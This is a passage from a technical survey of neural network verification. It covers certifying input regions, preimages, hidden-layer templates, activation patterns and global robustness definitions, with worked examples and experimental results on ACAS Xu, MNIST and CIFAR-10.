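Splitting certifies the disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, which interval arithmetic alone could not settle. When the square around the disc is cut into quarters, three pass immediately. The fourth, where both inputs are positive, needs three more rounds of quartering. In the end, 13 boxes pass, and the other three don't matter because they lie entirely outside the disc. If the question had been about the whole square, step 3 would have found the counterexample (0.6, 0.6).

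The boxes can be very large where the network is flat. One interval calculation certifies the box where both inputs lie between −1000 and 0.

If the margin falls to exactly zero somewhere in the region, the splitting can go on forever around that point. Dillig and Chaudhuri combine a gradient-based search for counterexamples with a search for a proof. Their procedure is complete only up to a tolerance δ, so it may reject a region because of an input whose margin is positive but no larger than δ.

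Splitting also scales poorly with dimension, though less uniformly than a grid. Halving every input's range once produces 32 boxes for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for 784. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe splitting on inputs as a strategy for low-dimensional control tasks. Verifiers for images usually start from a small ball around one image and split on neurons instead.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

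The standard example of a low-dimensional task is ACAS Xu, the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision-avoidance system for drones. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with 45 neural networks. Each takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two other values, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice, determine which network to use. That network scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

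Every input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can describe a situation by giving a range for each one, and those ranges form a box. One standard property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" in the box where the other aircraft is almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. A proof of this property covers every encounter in the box, including those nobody has simulated.

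The winner of the 2026 competition settled all the collision-avoidance queries, so proving a rule over a large box is now routine for networks this small. This result does not show how to choose boxes when no rule describes them.

### Regions suggested by labelled data

Gopinath and colleagues use labelled data to find candidate regions. They start from k-means, which divides points into k clusters so that each point is closest to the average of its own cluster. They first run it with k set to the number of labels. If a cluster contains several labels, they run k-means again inside it, with k set to the number of labels there, and repeat until each cluster has only one label.

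Each cluster then becomes a ball centred on the average of its members. The radius is the members' average distance from the centre rather than the largest, because the outskirts of a cluster contain few examples and the correct label might change there. Some members therefore fall outside the ball. The method verifies the densest clusters first, measuring density as the number of members divided by the radius.

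For each wrong label, Reluplex, an early complete verifier, searches the ball for an input where the network scores that label at least as well as the cluster's own label. If it proves that no such input exists for any wrong label, the whole ball is safe.

For ACAS Xu, the researchers built the clusters with ℓ2 distances, but Reluplex cannot represent an ℓ2 ball. They instead checked the ℓ1 ball of the same radius, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. The ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, but with five inputs it fills only about 5% of the ℓ2 ball's volume.

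Clustering 2,662,704 labelled inputs for one of the 45 networks produced 7,100 clusters with several members and 146 with only one. Reluplex ran for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest clusters.

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Safe for every wrong label | 18 |
| Safe for some wrong labels, with a timeout on the rest | 9 |
| Timeout on every wrong label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

The paper gives no result for the other four. The 18 safe balls correspond to a small fraction of the 7,246 clusters, and the space between clusters would remain uncertified even if all of them had passed.

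On MNIST, the researchers tested the balls for the ten densest of 4,524 clusters with several members, and none was safe. Reluplex found a counterexample for every wrong label in eight of the balls, and for every wrong label but one in the other two.

### Safety against one wrong label

For each of the nine partly safe clusters, there is a proof that the network never chooses a particular wrong label anywhere in the cluster. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness. In their example, the designers of a car that recognizes traffic lights may require that it never mistake green for red, or the reverse, but tolerate it mistaking green for yellow.

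A targeted proof for a region shows that the network will not give any input in it one named wrong label. A new input y in the region could still get any other wrong label. Targeted proofs are useful when some mistakes are much worse than others, and they let a verifier that runs out of time report the labels it has already ruled out. Proofs that rule out every wrong label together form an ordinary certificate for the region.

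### Computing the region from the network

A program can compute the set of all inputs to which the network gives a certain label, called the label's preimage, instead of testing a region proposed in advance. Computing the preimage exactly is too slow for all but tiny networks, so most methods compute an under-approximation, which is a smaller set that lies entirely inside it. The network is therefore proven to give that label to every input in the smaller set.

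*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds its certified set from the linear bounds on ReLUs that complete verifiers use. These bounds combine into a linear function that never exceeds the margin over a given box. An ordinary verifier checks whether this function is positive on the whole box, while PREMAP keeps the part where it is positive, even if that is only half the box.

Take the square from −1 to 1 in the running example. There ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2, so

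m(x1, x2) ≥ 1 − (x1 + 1)/2 − (x2 + 1)/2 = −(x1 + x2)/2.

Every input with x1 + x2 < 0 therefore belongs to class A. This inequality covers 57% of class A's area in the square. Splitting the square at x1 = 0 makes the first ReLU linear in each half and raises the coverage to 86%. Splitting the right half again at x2 = 0 makes the bounds exact and raises the coverage to 100%. The sloping edges of these pieces can follow the decision boundary of a ReLU network, so this method can eliminate the uncertified strip that the grid method leaves. Each input next to the boundary still has only a very small robust ball around it.

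To use the result at a new input y, a program only has to check that y satisfies a list of linear inequalities. These inequalities also give y a certified radius. The edge of an inequality a·y + b > 0 is at an ℓ2 distance of (a·y + b)/‖a‖₂ from y, and the smallest of these distances is a valid radius. The piece x1 + x2 < 0 gives the point (−0.25, −0.25) a radius of 0.354. After the first split, the edge at x1 = 0 is only 0.25 away, so the radius falls even though the certified region has grown. A radius that reflects the larger region has to be computed from the union of the pieces.

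### How much of the preimage current methods reach

The usual score is the volume of the certified set divided by the volume of the preimage within the chosen input region. The table's first five rows come from Zhang and colleagues. The last two come from *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025), which improved the method and gave it ten minutes per case.

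| Task | Hidden layers | Coverage | Average or single time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | Nine small networks | 91% | 11 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 layers of 64 | 76% | 31 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2 layers of 64 | 75% | 76 s |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | 2 layers of 256 | 75% | 590 s |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.09 | 6 layers of 100 | 75% | 366 s |
| Traffic signs, small patch | 3 layers of 300 | 88% | 109 s |
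| Traffic signs, small patch | 3 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 71% | 204 s |

The programs stopped at a target coverage, which was 90% for the first row and the traffic signs and 75% for the rest, so some of these figures could be higher. But the formation task already took 677 pieces to reach 75%, and Zhang and colleagues found that the number of pieces rises steeply as the target approaches 100%. An exact method by Matoba and Fleuret needed 131 pieces and 6,363 seconds on average for the collision-avoidance networks, while PREMAP needed 15 pieces.

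The certified region is a box of physical states in the first four rows, which are control tasks, and surrounds a single image in the image rows. Each image region varies only a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture. Pixels inside the patch can take any colour, so these regions contain images at an ℓ∞ distance of up to 1 from the original, far beyond any radius in the competition. Every pixel outside the patch is fixed, so another photograph of the same sign would lie outside the region.

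The coverage figure is an estimate from random samples. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, treats it as a signal to stop refining, not as a formal guarantee. The guarantee covers each input inside the pieces and doesn't depend on the estimate.

This matters most in high dimensions. For one MNIST image and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04, α,β-CROWN ran out of time, while PREMAP produced two pieces that contained every sampled input. Those pieces don't certify the whole ball, because a counterexample could lie in a volume so small that no sample hit it. Coverage is also measured by volume, which counts every combination of input values equally, so 75% coverage doesn't mean that three in four real inputs are covered. Björklund and colleagues let the user weight inputs by how likely they are, which brings the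 figure closer to the share of real inputs covered.

### Looking for the largest balls

Another approach keeps the norm ball but moves its centre. In the running example, moving it from the origin to (−1, −1) raises the exact radius from 0.707 to 2. The larger disc touches the boundary at two points, (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024) automate this search in *LEVIS*. Their program finds the counterexample nearest the current centre, and the distance to it is the exact radius there. It then looks for boundary points in opposite and perpendicular directions, moves the centre to the average of all these points, and repeats until the radius settles. They prove that for a bounded region the final ball touches the boundary in at least two places. On a power-grid network with three inputs, the final ball's radius was three to nine times those of a fixed-centre ball and a Lipschitz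 ball.

A second program finds many balls, centring each new one at a known safe point just outside those already found. Most of the balls it found for the power grid were small and lay near the boundary, where the strip of failing grid cells would be.

For image networks with 894 neurons, finding one ball took an average of 1.34 seconds on MNIST and 5.96 seconds on CIFAR-10. Most of the MNIST balls were small, with a radius below 0.07, while the two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart. The certificate can also be unsound, because the fast solver is guaranteed to find the nearest counterexample only under certain conditions. If it returns one slightly further away, the radius is too large. Chehade and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.004.

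No method is likely to list every safe region of a large network's input space. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, point out that this problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. Their faster method estimates the network's range of outputs statistically, so the regions it finds are safe with a stated probability, not with certainty.

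### The correct label throughout a region

All these methods can prove that the network gives one label throughout a region, but not that the label is correct. In a ball around a known input, that input's correct label shows what the network should answer nearby (Boetius and Leue, 2023, *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*), but an arbitrary region has no such reference point.

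The objection is particularly serious for preimages, because the network determines the region. A computed preimage of "stop sign" describes where the network outputs "stop sign", including any inputs where it is wrong. Clusters of labelled data are better grounded, but they assume that everything between the examples has the same label. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that if the training data are not representative, the cluster and the network could have the same label and both be wrong for part of the region. The proof would then certify the wrong label for that part.

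In control tasks, the correct label can come from rules about the physical situation. Zhang and colleagues use a parking task in which a network receives a position on a 2 by 2 map and must name the parking lot it belongs to. The first lot is the square where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1, so the correct answer is known at every point in it. One can then try to prove that the network answers correctly on at least 90% of the square. The ACAS Xu property works similarly, but it only rules out one answer, without specifying which of the other four is best. Many safety rules have this form, and a targeted proof is enough for them.

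Experts can also decide which counterexamples count. The developers of ACAS Xu told Gopinath and colleagues that a meaningful counterexample should have the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network handles correctly. With those three values fixed, Reluplex found no counterexample in two of the six failing clusters. It still found counterexamples in the other four, and the experts accepted these as valid but considered them borderline and unimportant. This check proves less about each ball because it covers only slices of it.

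No list of pixel ranges describes every picture of a stop sign, but an engineer can describe a physical change that doesn't alter the correct label. Björklund and colleagues model a sunbeam on a stop sign as a triangle of pixels that may become brighter, up to pure white, but never darker. A person would still recognise the sign, so every image in the region has the same correct label as the original photograph.

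## Certifying sets defined at the network's hidden layers

Pixel ranges describe a set of photographs badly, but images of the same thing often produce similar values at a network's hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the scores. We can therefore define a set of inputs by their values at a hidden layer. A proof about that set covers every new input that falls into it, however far its pixels are from those of any tested image.

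In the running example, the hidden layer has two neurons with outputs h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2). The inputs (0, 0) and (−3, −5) are 5.8 apart in ℓ2, but both give h1 = h2 = 0. The rest of the network computes 1 − h1 − h2 from these two numbers alone, so its output is 1 for both inputs.

Two images rarely produce the same hidden values in a large network, but the hidden values of similar images tend to grow closer from layer to layer. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) measured a related effect in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, using a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. They computed bounds on every neuron for two sets of altered versions of the same image. The first set was the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around the image. The second set allowed the four pixels of a 2 by 2 patch to take any value, so many of its members lay far outside the ball.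 The patch's bounds lay inside the ball's bounds for 61% of the patches after the first layer and 83% after the fifth.

Some of this comes from imprecision rather than similarity. The ball's bounds loosen as they pass through the layers, so they contain hidden values that no input in the ball can produce. These extra values help only if the remaining layers still give everything within the bounds the same label.

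### Templates

A template is a set of hidden-layer values already proved to lead to one label. Fischer and colleagues build and use templates as follows:

1. Take a certified ball around a known input and compute a lower and an upper bound for each neuron at layer k. These bounds form a box.
2. Enlarge the box for as long as a verifier can prove that the remaining layers give every point in it the same label, and store the result.
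3. For a new input y, compute the layer-k box of the ball around y. If it fits inside the template, the ball is certified. If it doesn't, continue through the remaining layers as usual.

The proof that this is sound takes two lines:

- Every input z in the ball around y has layer-k values inside the new box, and therefore inside the template.
- The remaining layers give every point in the template one label, so z has that label.

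A template's limits apply at layer k, whereas an ordinary proof depends on the limits of its own input ball. The verifier recomputes everything before layer k for each new ball.

In the running example, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4 around the origin gives a box in which h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 0.4. The score 1 − h1 − h2 is positive whenever h1 + h2 is below 1, so the box can be enlarged to let each range from 0 to 0.49. Throughout the ball of radius 0.35 around a new input, (−3, 0.1), h1 is 0 and h2 is between 0 and 0.45. These values lie inside the enlarged box, so the new ball is certified. No certified ball around the origin could include this ball, because the exact ℓ∞ radius at the origin is 0.5.

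A failed match does not show whether a ball contains a counterexample. The ball of radius 0.2 around (−1, 0.5) does not fit the template because its h2 values range from 0.3 to 0.7, yet the margin never falls below 0.3. Another template, with h1 up to 0.1 and h2 up to 0.89, would cover this ball, so a verifier keeps several templates. A smaller ball may also fit where a larger one does not. Around (0.15, 0.15), the ball of radius 0.4 does not fit and contains a counterexample, but the ball of radius 0.34 fits. The exact robust radius there is 0.35.

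### How many unseen digits match

Fischer and colleagues built templates from MNIST training images and tried them on the whole test set. They computed the hidden-layer shapes of the training balls their verifier could certify, grouped these shapes into clusters of about 50, and drew the smallest box around each cluster. An exact solver then checked each box. Where it found a counterexample, they cut off the part of the box around it with a flat plane and checked again. They merged boxes whenever the merged box still passed, and kept up to 25 templates per digit at each of layers 3 and 4. Finally, they stretched each template in up to ten steps of 5%, for as long as the proof held.

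The table gives the share of test images whose whole ball fitted inside a template.

| Type of template | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 59.2% | 47.4% |
| Boxes, stretched | 60.6% | 49.2% |
| Boxes with cuts | 64.3% | 52.9% |
| Boxes with cuts, stretched | 65.2% | 54.5% |

Balls around training images in pixel space cover none of these test images, so the proofs reach much further at a hidden layer. Depth matters a great deal, since at ε = 0.05 plain boxes matched 28.4% of the test balls at layer 3 and 57.6% at layer 4. The number of templates also matters. A single box per digit at each layer matched only 20.7%.

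The network was a favourable case. It had five layers of 100 neurons and was trained with DiffAI, which trains networks to have bounds that a verifier can prove. It classified 94% of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 93% at ε = 0.1. Nearly every ball that matched a template would therefore have passed a direct check too. An exact check of the template could in principle certify balls that the faster verifier cannot, but Fischer and colleagues did not observe this.

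The templates saved little time. Verifying the whole test set at ε = 0.05 took 292 seconds without templates and 241 with stretched boxes, or about 29 and 24 milliseconds per image. The templates with cuts matched more balls but took slightly longer overall, because each match is slower to check. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, building the templates takes several hours. If it took two hours, saving 5 milliseconds per image would make up for the building time after about 1.4 million new images.

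Templates start saving time sooner when one image generates many similar queries. A verifier has to check 729 positions to certify a digit against a 2 by 2 patch placed anywhere in the image. Fischer and colleagues used templates to speed up patch queries on digits and CIFAR-10 images by factors of 1.2 to 2, and queries about small rotations and changes of brightness and contrast by factors of 1.6 to 2.9.

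### Unstable neurons and the limits of templates

A template with a wider box can cover more balls, but the label is harder to prove on it. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, explain this conflict through unstable neurons, which the bounds allow to be either on or off. If a ball's box fits inside a template, every neuron that is unstable for the ball is also unstable for the template. A template that covers several balls therefore has all of their unstable neurons, and each one loosens the bounds in later layers.

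Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and each of ten balls leaves ten of them unstable. If the same ten are unstable for every ball, a shared template may have only those ten unstable neurons. If no two balls share an unstable neuron, all 100 are unstable in the template, and an attempt to prove its label will probably fail.

Das and colleagues measure the difference by the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a fraction p of the queries. If the balls have the same ten unstable neurons, the share is 90% at both p = 0.9 and p = 1. If they have none in common, it falls from 100% at p = 0.9 to zero at p = 1. A steep fall as p approaches 1 therefore means that the instability is spread over many neurons, and that a template for nearly all the queries would have to account for most of it.

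They computed this share for twelve networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 by six different methods. A higher share usually went with a higher match rate. The exceptions were early layers of two CIFAR-10 networks, where most neurons were jointly stable but few queries matched. Joint stability is necessary for a good template but does not ensure that the bounds match.

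The researchers then timed 750,000 queries on each of a mixed set of networks. Each query let an attacker change a chosen set of pixels in one of ten images, sometimes more than a hundred pixels at once. They compared the earlier policy of using one template at each of layers 2 and 3 with their own tool, FastCert. FastCert tries 200 sample queries at each candidate layer and uses templates only where they should save time. The table shows part of the results for one verifier. A speed below 1 means templates slowed verification.

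| Training data and method | Matches, fixed layers | Speed | Matches, FastCert | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certifiable against patches (large) | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
| MNIST, adversarial examples | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, certifiable against patches (large) | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial examples | 0.0% | 0.92 | 10.2% | 1.05 |
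| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

In the experiments where matches were rare, the fixed policy slowed verification by up to 14%. For the MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, matches were rare because of the choice of layers, and better layers raised the match rate from 0.5% to 88.7%. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, FastCert found no useful layer.

Even frequent matches may save little time if they come in late layers. If every layer takes equally long, a match at layer 5 of 7 saves at most two sevenths of the work on that query. On the convolutional networks, FastCert matched between 68% and 92% of the queries but was never more than 8% faster. Fischer and colleagues had anticipated this problem. Neurons in the early layers of such networks each depend on only a small part of the image, so templates work best in the later layers that combine those parts.

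All these queries started from the same image as the template, and Das and colleagues leave reuse between different images to future work. Matching is probably harder between different images. A neuron that is on throughout one ball and off throughout another is stable for each ball but unstable for any template that covers both. Das and colleagues found no such neurons among the queries from a single image, but different images can easily put the same neuron in opposite states. The 65% that Fischer and colleagues reached on unseen digits therefore shouldn't be expected of an ordinary photograph classifier.

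### Verifying similar balls together

An engineer who already has the new inputs can verify them in groups instead of matching them against stored templates. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* introduces BaVerLy, a complete verifier that bounds each ball separately up to a chosen layer. It then checks whether the remaining layers give a different label to any point in the resulting boxes. If they don't, every ball in the group is robust. Otherwise, BaVerLy verifies the ball whose box contains that point by itself and continues with the others.

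At the layer where the balls join, the search covers only the boxes, not the gaps between them. A single large box around the group would include those gaps, which contain many hidden values that no ball produces. BaVerLy also accounts for unstable neurons when it chooses its groups. It runs each image through the network, records which ReLUs are on, and groups the images whose records differ least.

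On 20 sets of 100 images each, BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying the balls one at a time. In the best case, it cut verification time from 23.6 hours to 5.8. The networks had been trained on adversarial examples, so the gain did not depend on training for certifiability.

In one test comparing hidden layers with pixels, the researchers put a box around each group at the input layer, and the verifier processed about 75 of 100 images of the digit 0 in ten hours, proving at most two robust. BaVerLy joined the balls at a hidden layer instead and reached a result for all 98 correctly classified images in 1.4 hours, proving 95 robust.

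BaVerLy verifies only the balls it receives, so an input that arrives later needs a new run. Verifying a group shows that each of its boxes leads to one label, so every box is a valid template. But these boxes fit tightly around known balls, and a new ball would seldom fit inside one unless somebody enlarged the box first.

### Activation patterns

A template limits the value of every neuron in a layer. An activation pattern lists only the neurons that must be on and those that must be off, in any of the hidden layers, and ignores the rest. Geng and colleagues proposed such patterns in 2023.

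They extract a pattern for each class from the training images, using a threshold δ between 0.5 and 1. A neuron must be on if it is on for at least a share δ of the class's images, and off if it is on for at most a share 1 − δ. All other neurons are free. With δ = 1, every training image of the class follows the pattern. Lowering δ constrains more neurons, so fewer inputs follow the pattern, but it becomes easier to prove that they all receive the class's label.

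The complete verifier Marabou then checks the pattern. ReLU(t) becomes t, with the condition t ≥ 0, for a neuron that must be on, and 0, with the condition t ≤ 0, for a neuron that must be off. Marabou therefore doesn't have to split these neurons into on and off cases, which removes much of what makes verification slow. If Marabou finds that no input meets all the conditions and gets a different label, every input that follows the pattern has the class's label. To test whether a new input follows the pattern, one runs the network on it and compares the states of the listed neurons with the pattern.

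In the running example, the pattern "both neurons off" holds in the quarter of the plane where neither input is positive. The score difference is 1 throughout that region, so the proof is immediate.

### Whose 84%

The table shows how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow the patterns that Geng and colleagues extracted.

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 | Images of any digit that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
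|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 of 1,135 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 of 1,135 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 of 1,135 | 7.8% | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, each listed neuron excludes at most 1% of the training images, but different neurons exclude different images, so the exclusions add up and coverage falls quickly.

The pattern for 1 at δ = 1 is too broad to verify. Even among images that follow it and lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2 from one image of a 1, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels. At δ = 0.99, Marabou ruled out all nine for every image that follows the pattern, at any distance.

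This result covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 9.6% of the whole test set. Geng and colleagues summarise it as covering 84% of the MNIST data, but 84% is the share of the 1s alone. At the same δ, the patterns for the other digits cover between 71% and 82% of their own test images, but the proof over all possible images applies only to the 1, whose images resemble one another more than those of any other digit. If the proofs for all ten digits succeeded, the patterns would cover 78% of the test set.

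For all ten digits, the researchers proved that no input can follow two patterns when δ = 0.99. At δ = 1, for any pair of patterns, they could construct an input that followed both. Proving that patterns don't overlap is weaker than proving their labels. Patterns proven to have different labels can't overlap, because an input in both would need two labels, but patterns that don't overlap may still contain misclassified inputs.

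A proven label can be wrong, as in the 24 matches with another digit's pattern. A pattern's region also contains images that don't look like any digit.

### Patterns confined to a ball

When a pattern is too broad to certify on its own, Geng and colleagues restrict it to a ball around one image. The proof then covers the inputs in the ball that follow the pattern.

They tested this on seven digit images from the 2021 verification competition, each with a ball known to contain counterexamples. With δ = 0.99, the combined proof succeeded at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 for all seven images and at 0.3 for six. The proof does not cover the counterexamples still in those balls because they do not follow the pattern, and an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that do. For new inputs, using a ball also brings back the problem of the distances between images.

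On CIFAR-10, every proof had to be restricted to a ball around an image. Geng and colleagues used a small convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs and seven images whose balls were known to contain counterexamples. No pattern existed at δ = 1. For each image, they checked only one wrong label, the next in the list of classes, so the proofs are targeted. The table shows how many of the seven proofs succeeded.

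| ℓ∞ radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The largest radius, 0.12, is ten times the smallest, but a proof at that radius around a training image still doesn't cover most test images. Lowering δ to 0.90 also shrinks the pattern, and on MNIST fewer than one test image in ten remained inside it.

### Patterns with fewer neurons

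A pattern extracted this way lists every neuron that behaves consistently, whether or not the proof needs it. Dropping a neuron from the pattern can only enlarge the region it covers, so Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for patterns from which no neuron can be dropped without making the proof fail.

The simplest method starts with the full pattern and removes one neuron at a time. If the verifier can still prove the label, the neuron stays out; otherwise it goes back in. This needs up to one verifier call per neuron. A faster version removes random groups of neurons. Its number of calls grows roughly as s log n, where n is the number of neurons in the network and s is the number left in the final pattern.

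The result can depend on the order in which neurons are removed. For example, the altered network from an earlier section has score difference 1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 1000 × ReLU(x1 − 0.4), and the starting pattern has all three neurons off. Removing the third neuron leaves the region where x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0, and neither remaining neuron can then be removed. Removing the first neuron instead leaves the region where x1 ≤ 0.4 and x2 ≤ 0, and again neither remaining neuron can be removed. The second region is larger, although both patterns list two neurons.

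The 2024 paper illustrates the gain on the aircraft collision-avoidance system, for inputs in a head-on encounter where the network advises "weak left".

| Certified set | Share of the "weak left" region |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.2% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.6% |
| One pattern extracted from all three points | 10.6% |
| One pattern extracted from the whole region | 26.4% |
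| The same pattern after dropping neurons | 32.4% |

Most of the improvement came from extracting the pattern from more data, and two thirds of the region still had no proof.

Repeated verifier calls take too long on large networks, so a third method in the paper uses adversarial examples to guess which neurons matter. It keeps a neuron in the pattern if some adversarial example puts that neuron in the opposite of its required state. The verifier must then confirm the shortened pattern. This check was impractical for VGG-19, a large image classifier, so the patterns found there are unproven candidates.

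Describing a neuron only as on or off is also coarse. *BernBRS* (2026) uses patterns that confine neurons to intervals, and splits them further where the result is undecided. It returns one set of inputs that are certain to reach a target output, and a larger set that contains every input that does.

### What a match proves about the new input

When the ball around a new input fits a template, every input in that ball has the proven label, so an attacker who starts from the new input fails too. If the new input instead follows a verified pattern, the proof covers that input but not its surroundings. For example, the point (0.4, 0) in the altered network follows the pattern x1 ≤ 0.4 and x2 ≤ 0, so its label is certainly A, but the decision boundary is only about 0.0006 away.

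To certify a ball with a pattern, the verifier computes bounds for the ball around y and checks that every listed neuron stays in its required state. If the check succeeds, the whole ball follows the pattern and has the proven label. This requires some of the same computation as a template. In the running example, it certifies the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (−1, −0.5), because both neurons stay off throughout. The count of 959 images of a 1 includes each image that follows the pattern, whether or not the ball around it does. The number whose whole ball follows the pattern can't be higher and is probably lower.

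Both methods require computation on the new input. A template needs bounds, up to layer k, for the whole ball around that input. A pattern needs only an ordinary run of the network, but it may include neurons in the last hidden layer, and once those are computed, the label is only one step away. For a single known input, we therefore learn almost nothing about the label from a pattern match that we wouldn't learn by finishing the run.

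The pattern is more useful for inputs that have not arrived yet. The proof for the digit 1 means that if someone alters a matching image until the network gives it another label, the altered image no longer matches the pattern for 1. A system could therefore flag images that match no pattern. But the proofs do not rule out that the altered image matches the pattern for its new label.

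## Proving robustness for every pair of nearby inputs

Templates and activation patterns help only when a new input matches one. A proof of global robustness covers every pair of nearby inputs in a stated region, sometimes the whole input space, so it applies to any new input in that region. Nearby inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary get different labels. Such a proof has to allow for these pairs, and definitions of global robustness do this in different ways.

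### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

A classifier that is locally robust with radius ε at every input must give all inputs the same label. Any two inputs a and b can be joined by a straight line divided into steps no longer than ε. Each step stays inside the ball of radius ε around its starting point, where the label cannot change, so a and b have the same label. In the running example, 15 steps of at most 0.1 lead from the origin, in class A, to (1, 1), in class B, so the label must change during at least one step.

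Letting the radius vary from input to input doesn't help. On the way from a to b, the label first changes at some point p. Every ball around p, however small, contains inputs with a's label and inputs with another, so the exact radius at p is zero. On the line from the origin to (1, 1), p is (0.5, 0.5).

The argument requires a path from a to b that stays within the allowed inputs. Digital images form a grid, but the argument still works for any ℓ∞ radius of at least 1/255, because changing each pixel's brightness by at most one step per move turns any image into any other in at most 255 moves.

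It fails when the allowed inputs form separate pieces. In an earlier example, each of two coordinates had to lie between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1. A classifier that changes its label only across those gaps can be robust at every allowed input for any ℓ∞ radius below 0.4. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes fairness verifiers that rely on such gaps. These tools compare two inputs only if both have the same values for certain categorical features. Any label change caused by a continuous input alone then counts as a violation, which is too strict for most classifiers.

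### Limiting how far the scores can move

One way to make room for the boundary is to leave labels out of the definition. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call a network globally robust in a region if, for a chosen score sᵢ and every x and y in the region,

‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε implies |sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(y)| ≤ δ.

The property allows the label to change between x and y, as long as the score moves by no more than δ. If the property holds for every score, an input whose leading score exceeds every other score by more than 2δ keeps its label throughout the ball of radius ε, because the leading score can fall by at most δ and a rival can rise by at most δ.

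In the running example, the single output m is already a difference between two scores, so a margin above δ is enough. With ε = 0.1, m can change by at most 0.2, so every input where m is above 0.2 or below −0.2 keeps its label.

The weakness of this definition is that the steepest part of the network sets δ for every input. The altered network from an earlier section also subtracts 1000 × ReLU(x1 − 0.4), which raises δ to 100.2. No input in class A has a margin above 1, so the proof no longer covers any of them.

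Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, ask about labels directly. For a given class, they look for the smallest threshold t such that, for every x in that class and every y,

margin(x) ≥ t and ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε implies f(y) = f(x).

Inputs near the boundary have small margins, so the condition excludes them. For class A in the altered network, t is about 0.7. An input with x1 just above 0.3 can have a margin of 0.7 and still get a different label after a change of at most 0.1, but no input with a larger margin can. The definition also works for other kinds of change, such as brightening, shifting or rotating an image.

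### An extra class for "cannot certify"

Leino and colleagues give the classifier an additional output, written ⊥, which means that it declines to answer. Their classifier is globally robust at ε if, for every x and y,

‖x − y‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(y), or f(x) = ⊥, or f(y) = ⊥.

Regions with different labels must therefore lie more than ε apart, with ⊥ filling the space between them.

Their GloRo Nets compute a score for ⊥ from the ordinary scores. Let j be the leading class, let Kᵢ be a Lipschitz constant for score sᵢ, and let ρ be the radius to certify. Then

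s⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [sᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ρ].

Within a distance ρ of the input, the score of any other class i can rise by at most Kᵢρ, and the top score sⱼ can fall by at most Kⱼρ. If sⱼ is still the highest score after the score for ⊥ is added, no other class can overtake class j anywhere in the ball, so the original network is locally robust there. Otherwise, the extended network outputs ⊥.

Suppose three classes have scores 5, 3 and 2.5, with constants 4, 3 and 8. For ρ = 0.25, the second class could gain up to (4 + 3) × 0.25 = 1.75 on the first, and the third up to (4 + 8) × 0.25 = 3. Adding these gains to their scores gives 4.75 and 5.5. The ⊥ score is the larger of the two, 5.5, which exceeds the first class's 5, so the network abstains. For ρ = 0.125, the ⊥ score is 4, so the network returns the first class.

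Certifying each answer at ρ = ε/2 makes the classifier globally robust at ε. As an earlier section showed, two inputs with different labels that are both certified at ε/2 must be more than ε apart, so any two inputs within ε of each other get the same answer unless the network abstains on at least one.

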